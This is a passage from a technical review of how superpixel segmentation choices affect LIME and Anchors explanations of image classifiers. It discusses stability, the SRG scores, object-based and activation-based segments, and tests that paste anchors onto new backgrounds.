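In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) give another explanation for unstable weights. They explained one image twice with 16,384 copies each time, changing only the random seed, and the overlap between the two results was below 0.4 out of 1. They attribute this to the weights that LIME gives the copies. With 20 segments, a copy with half of them hidden gets a weight of about 10^−70, and even a copy with one hidden gets about 10^−7. Only about one copy in 50,000 has fewer than two segments hidden.

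This calculation uses straight-line distance, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggested for images in the LIME paper. According to Garreau and Mardaoui, the software uses cosine distance by default. Their formula then gives a half-hidden copy a weight of about 0.5, however many segments there are. Vanishing weights are thus a serious problem for the straight-line version of LIME, but they can't explain why the default version would get worse with more segments. Telnoff and colleagues, who also used straight-line distance, found that finer segmentations needed more copies before repeated runs agreed.

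### Light, noise and stripes

Segmentation algorithms group pixels by colour and position, without using the model, so anything that changes the colours can move the segment borders. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lists noise, partly covered objects and patterns such as zebra stripes among the causes of bad segments. Different objects can end up in one segment, particularly in medical images and in scenes where objects overlap. Noise can also change the sizes of the segments, and therefore the area that LIME marks as relevant.

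A traffic sign shows the same thing happening to an anchor. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, compared Anchors with VeriX, their own tool, which uses a logic solver to prove that its explanations hold. They ran both on two photographs of a "keep right" sign, one of which had strong light in the background. In that photograph the light distorted the segments, and the anchor took in a region at the top right that lies outside the sign. VeriX's explanation, which it builds pixel by pixel, looked more reasonable to them. (The photograph without the strong light had a different problem: the network read the sign as "yield" once another background replaced its own.)

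An anchor that includes a region outside the sign is not necessarily wrong. The network might have used the bright corner, just as the husky classifier used snow, or the segment might have entered the anchor because it also contained a piece of the sign. The anchor looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to cut the image again along the edge of the sign and see whether the outer piece stays in the anchor. A user who sees only the highlighted picture cannot do this, and may blame the network for a fault in the segmentation.

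### The empty parts of a "2"

Wu and colleagues also use a handwritten "2", white on black, to show how segments can leave out pixels that the network's prediction depends on. They cut the image into three parts and argue that Anchors would choose the two that contain the visible strokes. Most people would choose the same parts. But VeriX's explanation also includes scattered pixels of the black background. The prediction depends on the left side and the middle being black, because white pixels there could turn the "2" into a "0" or a "3".

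Three segments allow only eight anchors. If the third segment is all background, no anchor can combine the strokes with just a few empty places. An anchor that includes both must include the whole image, so it doesn't explain the prediction.

The example is hypothetical, and what Anchors would return depends on how it fills hidden segments. If it fills them with their average colour, a hidden black background stays black, so the prediction cannot change and the strokes have a precision of 100% as an anchor, whether or not the network relies on the background. LIME has the same problem. Garreau and Mardaoui gave a model large coefficients in the lower right corner of a digit image, where one segment was entirely black, and LIME gave that segment a weight of zero when it filled hidden segments with black.

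Coarse segments don't always produce small anchors. In Wu and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, anchors covered an average of 495 of the 784 pixels. An explanation that highlights 63% of such a simple image does little to narrow down what the network used.

### Don't readable explanations need coarse units?

A defender of these methods could answer that these drawbacks are necessary to make explanations understandable. Ribeiro and colleagues argue in the LIME paper that nobody can follow a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if every weight is available. The digits partly support this argument, since scattered single background pixels are harder to describe than "the top curve".

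A 400-pixel anchor for a 40-pixel mark includes surplus pixels, but it is acceptable if the user reads it as "something in here is enough". Two segmentations can also produce different explanations without either being false, because each explanation selects from a different set of segments.

But the need for coarse units does not justify any particular set of them. Words are natural units for text because readers already know what they mean, which is not true of a segment that contains half an ear and some grass. Sokol and Flach accept that automatic segmentation is practical when there are many images to explain, but they object that the default units may not be meaningful to the people who read the explanation, as they are supposed to be. Readability also does not justify treating everything outside the highlighted segments as irrelevant, because some of it may have mattered in ways the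 segments could not express.

Seldon's documentation recommends tuning the segmentation to get interpretable explanations. This is sensible if users choose the segments before they look at any anchors. If they keep adjusting the borders until the highlighted region looks right, they may get a convincing explanation that highlights a husky's face when the network relied on the snow.

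## How much do explanations change when only the segmentation changes?

Segmentation strongly affects the explanations that LIME and similar methods produce. On ordinary photographs, switching from a grid to SLIC segments improved explanations more than switching from LIME to another method. On scanned documents, the choice of segments often determined whether LIME exposed a shortcut that the network was probably using. But some of these experiments changed the number of segments as well as their borders, and nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on Anchors.

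### Malaria parasites marked by hand

In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, an early study, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared LIME's explanations with human judgement. They trained a neural network to recognise malaria in microscope images of blood cells, and it reached 96% accuracy on test images. They then picked 100 images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of the parasite, and marked the sign by hand. For the 85 cells that the network classified as infected, they compared the marked area with the segment to which LIME gave the highest weight.

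They compared regions using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Besides Quickshift and SLIC, they tried Felzenszwalb's algorithm, which joins similar neighbouring pixels into segments that vary widely in size. They also tried Compact-Watershed, which treats the image as a landscape and floods it from chosen starting points until the pools meet, while keeping the pools compact.

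| Segmentation | Mean overlap with the marked area | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.523 | 0.215 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.856 | 0.183 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.888 | 0.055 |
| SLIC | 0.964 | 0.012 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.979 | 0.006 |

Quickshift with default settings, which LIME normally uses, agreed least with the marked areas, and Compact-Watershed agreed most. However, Schallner and colleagues tuned every method except the default Quickshift to maximise the score they then used to compare them. Tuning alone raised Quickshift's score by 0.37, about three times the gap between the best and worst tuned methods, so the settings mattered more than the algorithm. Compact-Watershed also suits small, compact spots like these, and Schallner and colleagues expect it to do worse on large, uneven features. They planned a second test on photographs of stressed tobacco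 plants but dropped it when the network reached only 50% accuracy.

The highest scores are suspicious because an automatic segment would rarely match a hand-drawn outline to within 2%, let alone on nearly all of 85 images. One possible cause is scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.jaccard similarity score*, a function that, according to its documentation, returned plain accuracy for two-class data despite its name. Here, accuracy would be the share of pixels on which the two regions agree. If the parasite covers 2% of the picture and LIME highlights a different 2%, the true Jaccard coefficient is 0, but the share of agreeing pixels is 96%. A low score would then mostly mean that the highlighted segment was large. Schallner and colleagues do not name the code they used, so this is only a guess.

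A more basic problem is that the hand-drawn marks show where the parasite is, but the network may have used other parts of the image. If the network had relied on a stain at the edge of the slide, an accurate explanation would have scored badly.

### Scoring an explanation by hiding pixels

Two common scores, deletion and insertion, avoid this problem because they use the network's own outputs. Deletion hides pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the probability of the original class at each step. If the explanation is good, the probability falls quickly, so a low average is better. Insertion starts from a completely hidden image and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so a high average is better.

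Restoring the top 30% of pixels gives the same image as hiding the bottom 70%. Insertion is therefore equivalent to hiding the least influential pixels first.

Either score can mislead by itself. If a network loses confidence as soon as any part of a picture turns grey, the deletion score looks good for every explanation, including a random one. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, therefore subtract deletion from insertion and call the result symmetric relevance gain, or SRG:

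$$\mathrm{SRG}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl[f\bigl(x^{\text{least}}_k\bigr)-f\bigl(x^{\text{most}}_k\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here f is the probability of the original class, and K is the number of steps. The two images at step k have the same share of pixels hidden, the least influential ones in one image and the most influential in the other.

Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and the test hides a quarter of the pixels at a time. Hiding the most influential pixels first gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.26. Hiding the least influential first gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.62. The SRG is the difference, 0.36, or 36%. A random order scores about zero, and a negative score means the explanation's ranking is worse than chance.

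Blücher and colleagues ranked several explanation methods under 40 test set-ups that differed in the fill, the number of segments and the network. The deletion score produced 17 different rankings and the insertion score 23, so someone promoting a particular method could have picked a set-up that favoured it. SRG produced only seven rankings, which differed mainly in the order of the weaker methods.

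### A grid against SLIC on 1,000 photographs

Pihlgren and Främling used SRG to find out which parts of an explainer matter most. They built more than 300 explainers by combining different segmentations, ways of drawing the changed copies, and formulas for turning the network's outputs into attributions. They tested these explainers on three networks and 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, which took nearly a billion network runs.

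The comparison of segmentations is fairly well controlled. The grid had 49 cells and SLIC started from 49 centres, so the number of segments was about the same. Both versions covered hidden segments with the same average colour, and a Gaussian filter softened the borders so that a hidden segment faded into its surroundings.

The formulas included LIME, SHAP and two simpler ones. Prediction Difference Analysis (PDA) subtracts the average output when the segment is hidden from the original output. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanations) uses the average output when the segment is visible. The table gives the SRG in per cent for the versions with Gaussian smoothing, averaged over the three networks and all ways of drawing copies.

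| Formula | Grid, one score per segment | SLIC, one score per segment | Grid, one score per pixel | SLIC, one score per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDA | 14.9 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 17.6 |
| LIME | 15.0 | 17.4 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| SHAP | 14.6 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| RISE | 15.8 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

With one score per segment, LIME rose from 15.0 on the grid to 17.4 on SLIC, and the other three formulas gained between 2.2 and 2.9 points. On the grid, all four formulas were within 1.2 points of each other, so a LIME user would have gained more there by switching to SLIC segments than by switching formulas.

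Some of that closeness comes from the study's design, however. Pihlgren and Främling used eight combinations of sampling scheme and sample size, and in three of them all four formulas rank the segments identically, which shrinks the average gap between formulas. Over the other five combinations, the largest gap on the grid works out at about 1.9 points instead of 1.2, which is still slightly smaller than the gain from SLIC.

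The advantage of SLIC also shrinks when each pixel gets its own score. Because the borders are soft, a pixel near a border belongs partly to several segments, and its score can be a blend of theirs. Blending raised LIME from 15.0 to 16.8 on the grid with the same segments. Switching to SLIC then added only 1.4 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst formulas on the grid. Blending probably reduces some of the error caused by the grid's straight borders.

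### The number of copies matters more

The number and choice of changed copies the explainer draws had a larger effect than segmentation. LIME's SRG averaged 6.8% with 50 random copies, 24.1% with 400, and 25.8% with 4,000 or 8,000, depending on the network. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first few hundred copies.

LIME does badly with 50 copies because it has to estimate 50 unknowns (49 weights and a constant) from 50 outputs, which leaves no extra data to average out the noise. PDA and RISE only take averages, and they scored 16.0% with 50 random copies. The choice of formula therefore matters when there are few copies, though it barely affects the overall averages.

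Kernel SHAP usually favours copies with nearly all or nearly none of the segments hidden. In this test, those copies did worse than random ones, even for SHAP. At the largest sample size, SHAP's SRG was 18.8% with them and 24.0% with random copies. A study that compares "LIME" with "SHAP" as their developers supplied them may mainly measure this difference in how copies are chosen.

The 2.4-point gain from SLIC is an average over good and bad sampling schemes, so it might be larger or smaller with several thousand random copies.

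### Text boxes on scanned pages

Photographs contain the kind of regions that Quickshift and SLIC detect, but a scanned invoice is mostly white paper with small black marks, and these algorithms tend to cut through its words and tables. Telnoff and colleagues tested whether LIME would do better with segments that follow the page layout.

Researchers trained a network on 320,000 pages from RVL-CDIP and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three classes that it often confused. One version of the explanations used only the text boxes as segments. Others used a plain grid, or combined the boxes with a grid that divided the rest of the page. LIME hid segments by painting them black.

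To measure stability, they ran LIME several times on the same page with the same segments, changing only the random copies, and compared how the runs ranked the segments. A rank correlation of 1 means that two runs put the segments in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The last column below is SRG, calculated as average insertion minus average deletion.

| Segments | Agreement between runs | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
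|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one segment | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
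| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

(The deletion scores come from the paper's own table of results. Its prose gives 0.389 for the plain grid and swaps the figures for Quickshift and SLIC.)

Text boxes did far better than Quickshift or SLIC on every measure. The Quickshift results also show why the deletion score should be read together with the insertion score. Quickshift's deletion score of 0.073 is slightly better than SLIC's 0.089, but its insertion score is almost as low, so the network lost confidence quickly whichever segments were removed first. LIME's ranking of the Quickshift segments was hardly better than a random one.

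Strangely, adding the rest of the page as one segment to the text boxes turned the best result in the last column into the worst, and LIME's ranking became worse than chance. Yet this segmentation also gave the best linear fit of all nine versions, with LIME's formula reproducing 57% of the variation in the network's output. Telnoff and colleagues praise the fit but do not discuss the poor ranking.

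They also do not explain what happens to the rest of the page when only the text boxes are segments. If it always stays visible, every copy keeps the white paper, the ruled lines and the general layout, and the network never receives a mostly black page. Part of the text boxes' success would then come from an easier test. Treating the rest of the page as one extra segment would remove that advantage, since LIME would black out most of the page in half of the copies.

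### A shortcut that SLIC often missed

Agreement between runs measures only how noisy an explanation is for one set of segments, so an explainer that always ranked segments from left to right would score a perfect 1. The identification codes printed on many RVL-CDIP pages allow a more direct test, which compares how LIME ranks the same small region under two segmentations.

Earlier studies gave good reason to look for these codes. Telnoff and colleagues cite one which found that the codes affected between 25% and 50% of predictions on RVL-CDIP, and another in which networks became much less accurate when the codes were covered. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15 pages. When LIME used SLIC segments instead, the code fell outside the top five on ten of those pages and ranked as low as 71st.

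This matters much more to someone checking the network than a few points of SRG. With SLIC, the explanation did pick up the code on a page where the network seemed to depend on it very heavily, so a strong enough shortcut can still show up when the segment borders are bad.

The comparison is rough, though, because ranks are hard to compare when the number of segments differs. A segment ranked 39th out of 100 outranks more segments than one ranked 20th out of 25. Telnoff and colleagues also did not report covering the code on each of the 15 pages to see whether the prediction changed. That test would have shown directly whether LIME was right about those pages.

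### Borders or numbers?

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the stability of text boxes largely to their fit with the document's structure, but their results suggest that the number of segments matters at least as much. The most stable segments were the 16 cells of the plain grid, which are drawn without regard to the text. When the researchers kept the text boxes and divided the rest of the page more finely, agreement fell from 0.875 to 0.615, well below SLIC's score. They acknowledge this effect, which is consistent with LIME needing more copies as the number of segments grows.

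Using fewer segments can make an explanation more stable but less informative. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) compares several segmentations of a gorilla photograph over eight runs of LIME. Watershed was more stable than most of the others, but only because its segments were too broad. In the extreme case, a single segment covering the whole image would always get the same rank and explain nothing.

One way to separate the two effects is to hold the number of segments constant. Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and da Silva (2019), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases*, did this for images of tissue that might contain tumours. Since Quickshift offers the least control, they adjusted SLIC and Felzenszwalb's algorithm to match it, and kept only images that all three divided into the same number of segments, typically between 20 and 40. When they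 tried hundreds of segments, each was too small to affect the prediction, and LIME's weights fell almost to zero.

Even when two segmentation algorithms produce the same number of segments, a comparison between them is not completely fair, because one may produce 30 patches of similar size while the other produces one huge background and 29 fragments.

Blücher and colleagues tried another way to separate the effect of the number of segments from that of their shape. They hid random segments and measured the network's remaining confidence in its original prediction. They estimated the variation due to the number of segments at 0.074, about twice the 0.037 due to their shape. They tested the changed copies rather than finished explanations, but the result suggests that researchers who let the number vary could easily mistake its effect for that of better borders.

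The effect of the number of segments can also depend on the fill. Sokol and Flach's *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports a test on 100 ImageNet photographs, each cut into between 5 and 40 segments. When a single colour such as black or pink covered the hidden segments, the network's output changed by similar amounts whatever the number of segments. When each hidden segment was filled with its own average colour, the output changed less, and the difference between the two kinds of fill grew as the segments became smaller. Comparing 10 segments with 40 could therefore give different results depending on the fill.

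### The tests hide pixels too

SRG, insertion and deletion all hide parts of an image, as LIME does. If a network reacts strangely to grey or black patches, the explanation and its test can share an error. An explainer also has an advantage when the test uses the same fill as the explainer. Blücher and colleagues showed this with Shapley values in a test that filled hidden segments from the surrounding pixels. Shapley values calculated with that fill had an SRG of 0.47, while those calculated with an average colour had 0.40.

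Pihlgren and Främling replaced hidden pixels with an average colour in both the explainers and the test. This should not obviously favour SLIC over the grid, since both used the same colours, but the gain of 2.4 points might not hold for other fills. SLIC borders tend to follow the edges of objects, so a segment filled with a plain colour may leave a recognisable outline where a filled square would not. Run-to-run agreement also depends on the fill. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), it was 0.889 for standard LIME but 0.723 for a variant called LIME-G, although both used the same segments.

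The scoring in the comparison with hand-marked malaria parasites did not have this problem, but it had a worse one, because it measured agreement with people instead of with the network. SRG has the opposite weakness, since, as Pihlgren and Främling point out, nobody knows whether a higher score makes an explanation more useful to a person.

### No comparable test of Anchors

No published study seems to have varied only the segmentation for Anchors and measured how the anchors changed. The example of the traffic sign with strong light behind it suggests that segmentation matters, but the two photographs differed in more than their segments. Seldon calls meaningful superpixels "crucial" for interpretable anchors. Its version segments images with SLIC by default, while the original uses Quickshift, so two people using the default settings of different versions may get anchors made from different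 segments.

The LIME results are only a rough guide to what such a study would find. LIME and Anchors both depend on the segment borders. A small change in a LIME weight may not affect the picture the user sees, but a small change in precision can push a rule below the 0.95 threshold and make the Anchors search add another segment. However, many anchors may meet the threshold when a prediction is easy, and some of them might cover similar regions under either segmentation.

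The usual scores do not fit anchors well either. SRG needs a ranking of pixels, but an anchor only divides them into those inside and those outside. Precision cannot replace SRG, because it is measured on images in which whole segments are hidden. Changing the segment borders changes these images, so a precision of 0.95 with SLIC and one of 0.95 with Quickshift are measured on different sets of images. A fair comparison would have to test both anchors on the same set of perturbed images and measure how much the highlighted regions overlap.

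A comparison of segmentations would also need to allow for the randomness of the Anchors search. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) reports that when Anchors explained the same record from Compas, a tabular dataset on reoffending, 50 times, it returned about seven different rules on average. If image anchors vary as much, explanations could differ between two segmentations no more often than between two runs with the same segmentation.

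## Does better segmentation solve the problem?

Segments can limit what an explanation can express, so researchers have tried to get better ones from a large segmentation model, from people who draw them by hand, and from the network being explained. People tend to prefer the resulting explanations, and some scores improve. But the first two approaches rely on the assumption that segments that make sense to a person also suit the model. That assumption can fail when the model relies on a shortcut, which is when a user most needs the explanation.

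### Segments that follow objects

*Beyond Pixels* introduces DSEG-LIME, which replaces Quickshift with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a neural network that outlines objects in almost any picture. SAM's outlines overlap, since it may mark both a car and the car's door. DSEG-LIME drops outlines smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, with the door below the car. It assigns pixels that SAM left out to the nearest segment. LIME first runs on the top level, where the whole car is one segment. If the user wants more detail, DSEG-LIME splits the highest-scoring segments into their parts and runs LIME again.

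The main test used 100 images, the EfficientNetB4 network and 256 changed copies of each image. The researchers tuned four older algorithms to produce about as many segments as SAM, 21 on average. The table gives the results for standard LIME. The second and third columns show the number of images out of 100.

| Segments | Prediction survives when only the explanation is visible | Prediction changes when the explanation is hidden | Relative size of the explanation | Mean user rating (1–5) |
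|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 77 | 72 | 0.17 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 74 | 39 | 0.15 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 68 | 33 | 0.12 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 71 | 43 | 0.12 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 79 | 44 | 0.12 | 2.59 |

SAM's large advantage is in the third column, probably because a SAM segment covers the whole dog. Hiding that segment removes the dog, while hiding three SLIC patches may leave a leg and a tail in view. The second level of the tree supports this interpretation: when DSEG-LIME split the top segments into parts, hiding the explanation changed only 45 predictions instead of 72, although the explanations were almost as large as before. It is useful to know that a network's "dog" prediction depends on the dog, but this doesn't tell the user which features of the dog matter.

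SAM hardly improved stability when the number of segments was held roughly equal. Over 16 repeated runs, LIME's weights had an average standard deviation of 0.010 with SAM and 0.011 or 0.012 with the other segmentation methods. When the researchers hid segments one at a time in order of importance, standard LIME did worse with SAM than with SLIC (1.12 against 0.81, where lower is better), but three variants of LIME did better with SAM.

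The ratings come from 87 people recruited online, who each judged explanations of 20 images. They chose SAM's version as the best 60% of the time. They rated how well an explanation fitted their intuition about the predicted class, and *Beyond Pixels* acknowledges that an intuitive explanation may not reflect how the model works. SAM can also fail outright, as it did on a photograph of a hermit crab on sand, where it returned the whole image as a single segment and left LIME nothing to compare. SLIC divided the same photograph well enough for LIME to produce an explanation.

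### Segments drawn by hand

LIMEcraft, a tool by Hryniewska and colleagues, lets a user outline a region or upload a mask. A clustering algorithm then divides the inside and the outside separately, so no segment crosses the region's boundary. The user also chooses how many segments each part gets, for example to have small segments inside a skin lesion and large ones on the skin around it.

A doctor may know that two overlapping shadows on an X-ray belong to different organs, which no colour-based algorithm can detect. However, people can only outline features they already suspect matter. Someone who expects a lesion classifier to rely on lesions will outline the lesion carefully but may leave a ruler or a hair in one big background segment.

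LIMEcraft partly makes up for this by letting the user edit the selected region and run the model again. Hryniewska and colleagues tried it on a photograph of a harmless mole, using a network with 64.6% accuracy that gave the correct class a probability of 54.8%. Recolouring the mole changed the prediction to benign keratosis, at 99.8%. Enlarging the mole changed it to melanoma, at 52.9%. Removing the hairs also changed it to melanoma and lowered the probability of the correct class to 33.5%. They describe the effect of removing the hairs as not drastic, but a switch from "mole" to "melanoma" would matter a great deal to a patient. They also stress that a specialist has to judge which of these changes should affect the diagnosis.

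This is only one photograph, but the edits gave more specific information than a highlighted region could. A segment can show that the lesion matters, but showing that its colour matters requires changing the colour while keeping the shape the same.

### Segments from the network's own activations

In *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) try to segment images without relying on human ideas of what belongs together. As an image passes through a network, each layer produces a grid of numbers called activations. Their method stretches the grids from several layers to the size of the image, so that every pixel gets a list of numbers, and rescales the lists so that no layer dominates. It then groups pixels that the network represents in similar ways into "neuro-activated superpixels".

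In one example, networks trained on a dataset without a class for people processed a photograph of a person beside a car. SLIC and Felzenszwalb's algorithm outlined parts of the person. With five clusters, the neuro-activated version put the person in the same segment as the wheels, which suggests that the network barely represented the person as a separate object. That segment may be closer to what the network computes, even if a user might find it ugly. With ten clusters, the person had a separate segment.

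The method needs access to the network's internals, so it doesn't work in the black-box setting. The segments also vary from run to run because the clustering starts from random points. A deterministic alternative exists but takes much more computation.

Boubekki and colleagues averaged existing importance maps within neuro-activated segments and checked how well the highlighted area located the bird in photographs of birds. They did not test the segments with LIME or Anchors. For Grad-CAM++, a method that reads importance from a network's late layers, the share of images with at least 70% overlap between the predicted and true boxes rose from 9.9% to 31.0%. Averaging over SLIC segments raised it only to 11.0%. With another importance method on the network VGG16, however, neuro-activated segments lowered the share from 44.9% to 36.7%. When the researchers hid pixels and measured the change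 in the network's output, SLIC and neuro-activated segments scored about the same. The clearest improvement was therefore in locating the bird, which is a different task from identifying what the network used.

### A model's cues need not be objects

A classifier learns whatever separates the classes in its training images. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) looks for small changes to a picture that make a network predict a chosen class. For "granny smith", the changes included text-like marks, probably because many training photos of these apples had a stock agency's watermark. For "white shark", adding the bars of a cage was easier than making part of the picture look like a shark.

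A watermark may run across an apple, a table and the wall behind them. Unless SAM outlines the watermark as a separate object, each of the three segments contains part of it. If the part on the apple has the most effect, LIME highlights the neatly outlined apple and the user concludes that the network recognises apples, whereas a ragged SLIC patch might have raised suspicion.

Texture causes a similar problem within an object. EfficientNetB4 gave "zebra" as the most likely class for a cross between a horse and a zebra. The top level of DSEG-LIME highlighted the whole animal, and only the second level picked out the striped parts.

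Neuro-activated superpixels did better on one watermark. When Boubekki and colleagues clustered the activations for all the training images of birds, one cluster contained the watermark along with heads, tails, eyes and long feathers, a combination no object mask would group together. Units that make sense to humans can also work if the cue happens to be one of them. The text boxes of Telnoff and colleagues exposed the identification codes because a code is a piece of text.

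A segment that looks convincing can also be far from sufficient for the prediction. In *MOXIE*, Chowdhury and Dubey (2026) cut 50 images of blood cells into about 100 segments each, ran LIME, and then showed the network only the five highest-scoring segments on a black background. The network's confidence changed by more than 0.9 in 76% to 80% of the images, depending on which of four segmentation algorithms they used, so switching algorithms hardly helped.

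They also searched directly for sets of segments that preserve the prediction. The network had recognised one skin cancer with 99% confidence, but a set covering mainly the centre of the lesion gave a confidence of 2%. The confidence reached 69% only with 36% of the segments, including some from the surrounding skin and the edge of the picture.

The network may have relied on those outer regions, or they may simply have made the picture less strange, since a picture that is 95% black is unlike anything the network was trained on. LIME also does not guarantee that its top five segments are enough. Of the 50 skin images, 38 were classified as moles and kept nearly full confidence with about 1% of the image visible, so the network may classify almost any black picture as a mole.

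### Searching inside an object

Object segments could still serve as a starting point if a hierarchical method then divides the apple's segment to look for the watermark inside. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea down to single pixels. Its method repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions that fit together best in colour and shape, until one region covers the image. It then works back down the resulting tree, repeatedly splitting the region with the largest Shapley value and scoring the two parts. A fixed segmentation, even one from SAM, cannot be refined in this way.

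Each level of the tree doubles the number of regions. It also doubles the number of situations in which to test each region, because its sibling may be visible or hidden. A complete, balanced tree of depth d therefore takes on the order of

$$2^d\times 2^d=4^d$$

runs of the model. A 40-pixel mark in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels lies about ten halvings down, and 4^10 is about a million. ShapBPT avoids most of this by opening only the promising regions, at two runs per split, and Rashid and colleagues tested it with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs. They acknowledge that the cost of going deeper still grows exponentially. A mark with a strong colour may separate early, but a faint watermark probably won't.

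Splitting only the high-scoring regions can also miss important features. If a watermark pushes the output one way and its surroundings push it the other, the region containing both may score low and never be split. DSEG-LIME has the same weakness, since it splits only the top segments.

In a study with 20 participants, ShapBPT's explanation came first in 51% of 80 rankings, Grad-CAM's in 33% and LIME's in 10%. LIME was at a disadvantage because it used 1,000 altered copies of the image to estimate weights for 200 segments. In an earlier experiment, the same group had found that LIME's weights were nearly uniform in this setting. ShapBPT also did well on scores based on the model's output, so its advantage is not limited to how its explanations look.

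Still, some of the praise for tidy explanations assumes that the network relies only on the regions people find meaningful. On one network, the other methods gave a lot of importance to the background, and Rashid and colleagues call those maps confused and their own clear and focused. If the network did use the background, the maps they call confused were partly right. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) similarly praises its heatmaps for staying on meaningful regions and suppressing "irrelevant artifacts", but an artifact is relevant if the network relies on it.

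Stability can mislead in the same way. In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024), Gong, Zhang and colleagues averaged importance maps within segments and found that the maps of two separately trained networks became much more alike. Fidelity to each network changed little on two of three measures and improved on the third for the simplest kind of map. Segments that were too large reduced both stability and fidelity. Agreement between networks is valuable to someone studying a disease, but someone checking one particular network may need to see where it differs from the others.

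### No single measure of a good segmentation

Even when no classifier is involved, "better segmentation" has no single meaning. *SUPERVISE* (Walther, Giraud and Clément, 2026) compares 31 segmentation methods on seven datasets, using 20 measures. The measures fall into five families: agreement with regions marked by people, agreement with those regions' borders, uniform colour, regular shape, and topology, which includes whether fine segments nest inside coarse ones. Many measures overlap, and two are the same quantity on different scales, but a statistical analysis found the equivalent of 5.74 independent dimensions. One overall score would therefore lose a lot of information.

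On every dataset, a plain grid ranked last or second to last in accuracy and first in regularity. SPAM, which uses a large pre-trained segmentation model, was the most accurate method on four datasets but ranked 28th on retinal images, where the task is to separate thin blood vessels. A method that performs best on street scenes could therefore be a poor choice for medical images.

None of the 20 measures uses the output of the classifier being explained, and Walther and colleagues leave open how well their measures predict performance in later tasks. Their comparison also uses segments of roughly 15 by 15 to 40 by 40 pixels, which often means hundreds per image, while explainers commonly use a few dozen. Experiments with LIME suggest that the measures only weakly predict how well a segmentation works for explanation. In Pihlgren and Främling's test, the grid, despite its poor accuracy, was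 only 2.4 points behind SLIC on ordinary photographs and beat it on scanned pages.

### What this means for anchors

Alibi accepts any segmentation function, so a user could give Anchors SAM's masks or hand-drawn outlines. The explanation might then be easier to read, with "the dog's head" as the anchor instead of three patches that each include some grass. It could also locate a small cue more precisely if the cue had its own segment. With fewer rules to search, Anchors might be more stable, returning the same rule more often.

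Even with better segments, an anchor would still hold only for a required share of draws from the perturbation distribution D, and changing the segments also changes D. Suppose a model recognises a dog from one segment unless all the others are hidden, and each of the others is hidden with probability one half. If SAM produces five segments, the other four are all hidden in one draw in 16, so the anchor's precision is 93.75% and it fails the 95% threshold. If another algorithm divides the background more finely and produces 21 segments, the other 20 are all hidden in about one draw in a million, so the anchor passes easily even though the model has the same weakness.

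An image with few segments can be checked exhaustively. With five segments and a fixed fill colour, only 16 different copies contain the dog, so a program could run the network on all of them and calculate the precision without sampling error. It could also require the same prediction for all 16, which would give a guarantee without exceptions, but only for those 16 pictures. To cover other values of the hidden pixels, a tool has to analyse the network itself, as VeriX does pixel by pixel, which takes much more computation.

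## What happens to an anchor when the background is replaced?

Checking an anchor against every combination of hidden segments still tests only one way of filling them in. A simple way to test others is to cut the anchor out of its photograph, paste it over other photographs and run the model again. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with a beagle, and the network still predicted "beagle", but when Wu and colleagues later did it with a traffic sign, the network predicted a different sign.

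Wu and colleagues then repeated the test on 200 anchors, and about three quarters of them failed on at least one of 1,000 other images. This could happen even if every one of those anchors had the promised 95% precision.

### Beagles chosen because they worked

Ribeiro and colleagues show a row of composite images, including a beagle underwater and one with a human body. The Google network they used, Inception-V3, gives "beagle" a probability above 90% for every image in the row.

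That 90% is the network's confidence in its prediction for one picture, not the anchor's precision, which is how often the prediction stays the same when the background is replaced. A composite with a 40% probability of "beagle" still counts as a success when calculating precision if every other class scores lower.

Readers can't work out the anchor's precision from the figure, because the caption makes clear that it shows only composites that scored above 90%. Ribeiro and colleagues do not report how many composites they made, or how many of them changed the prediction. Even if an anchor held on only a fifth of backgrounds, someone could still fill a row with high-scoring beagle composites by making enough of them and printing the best.

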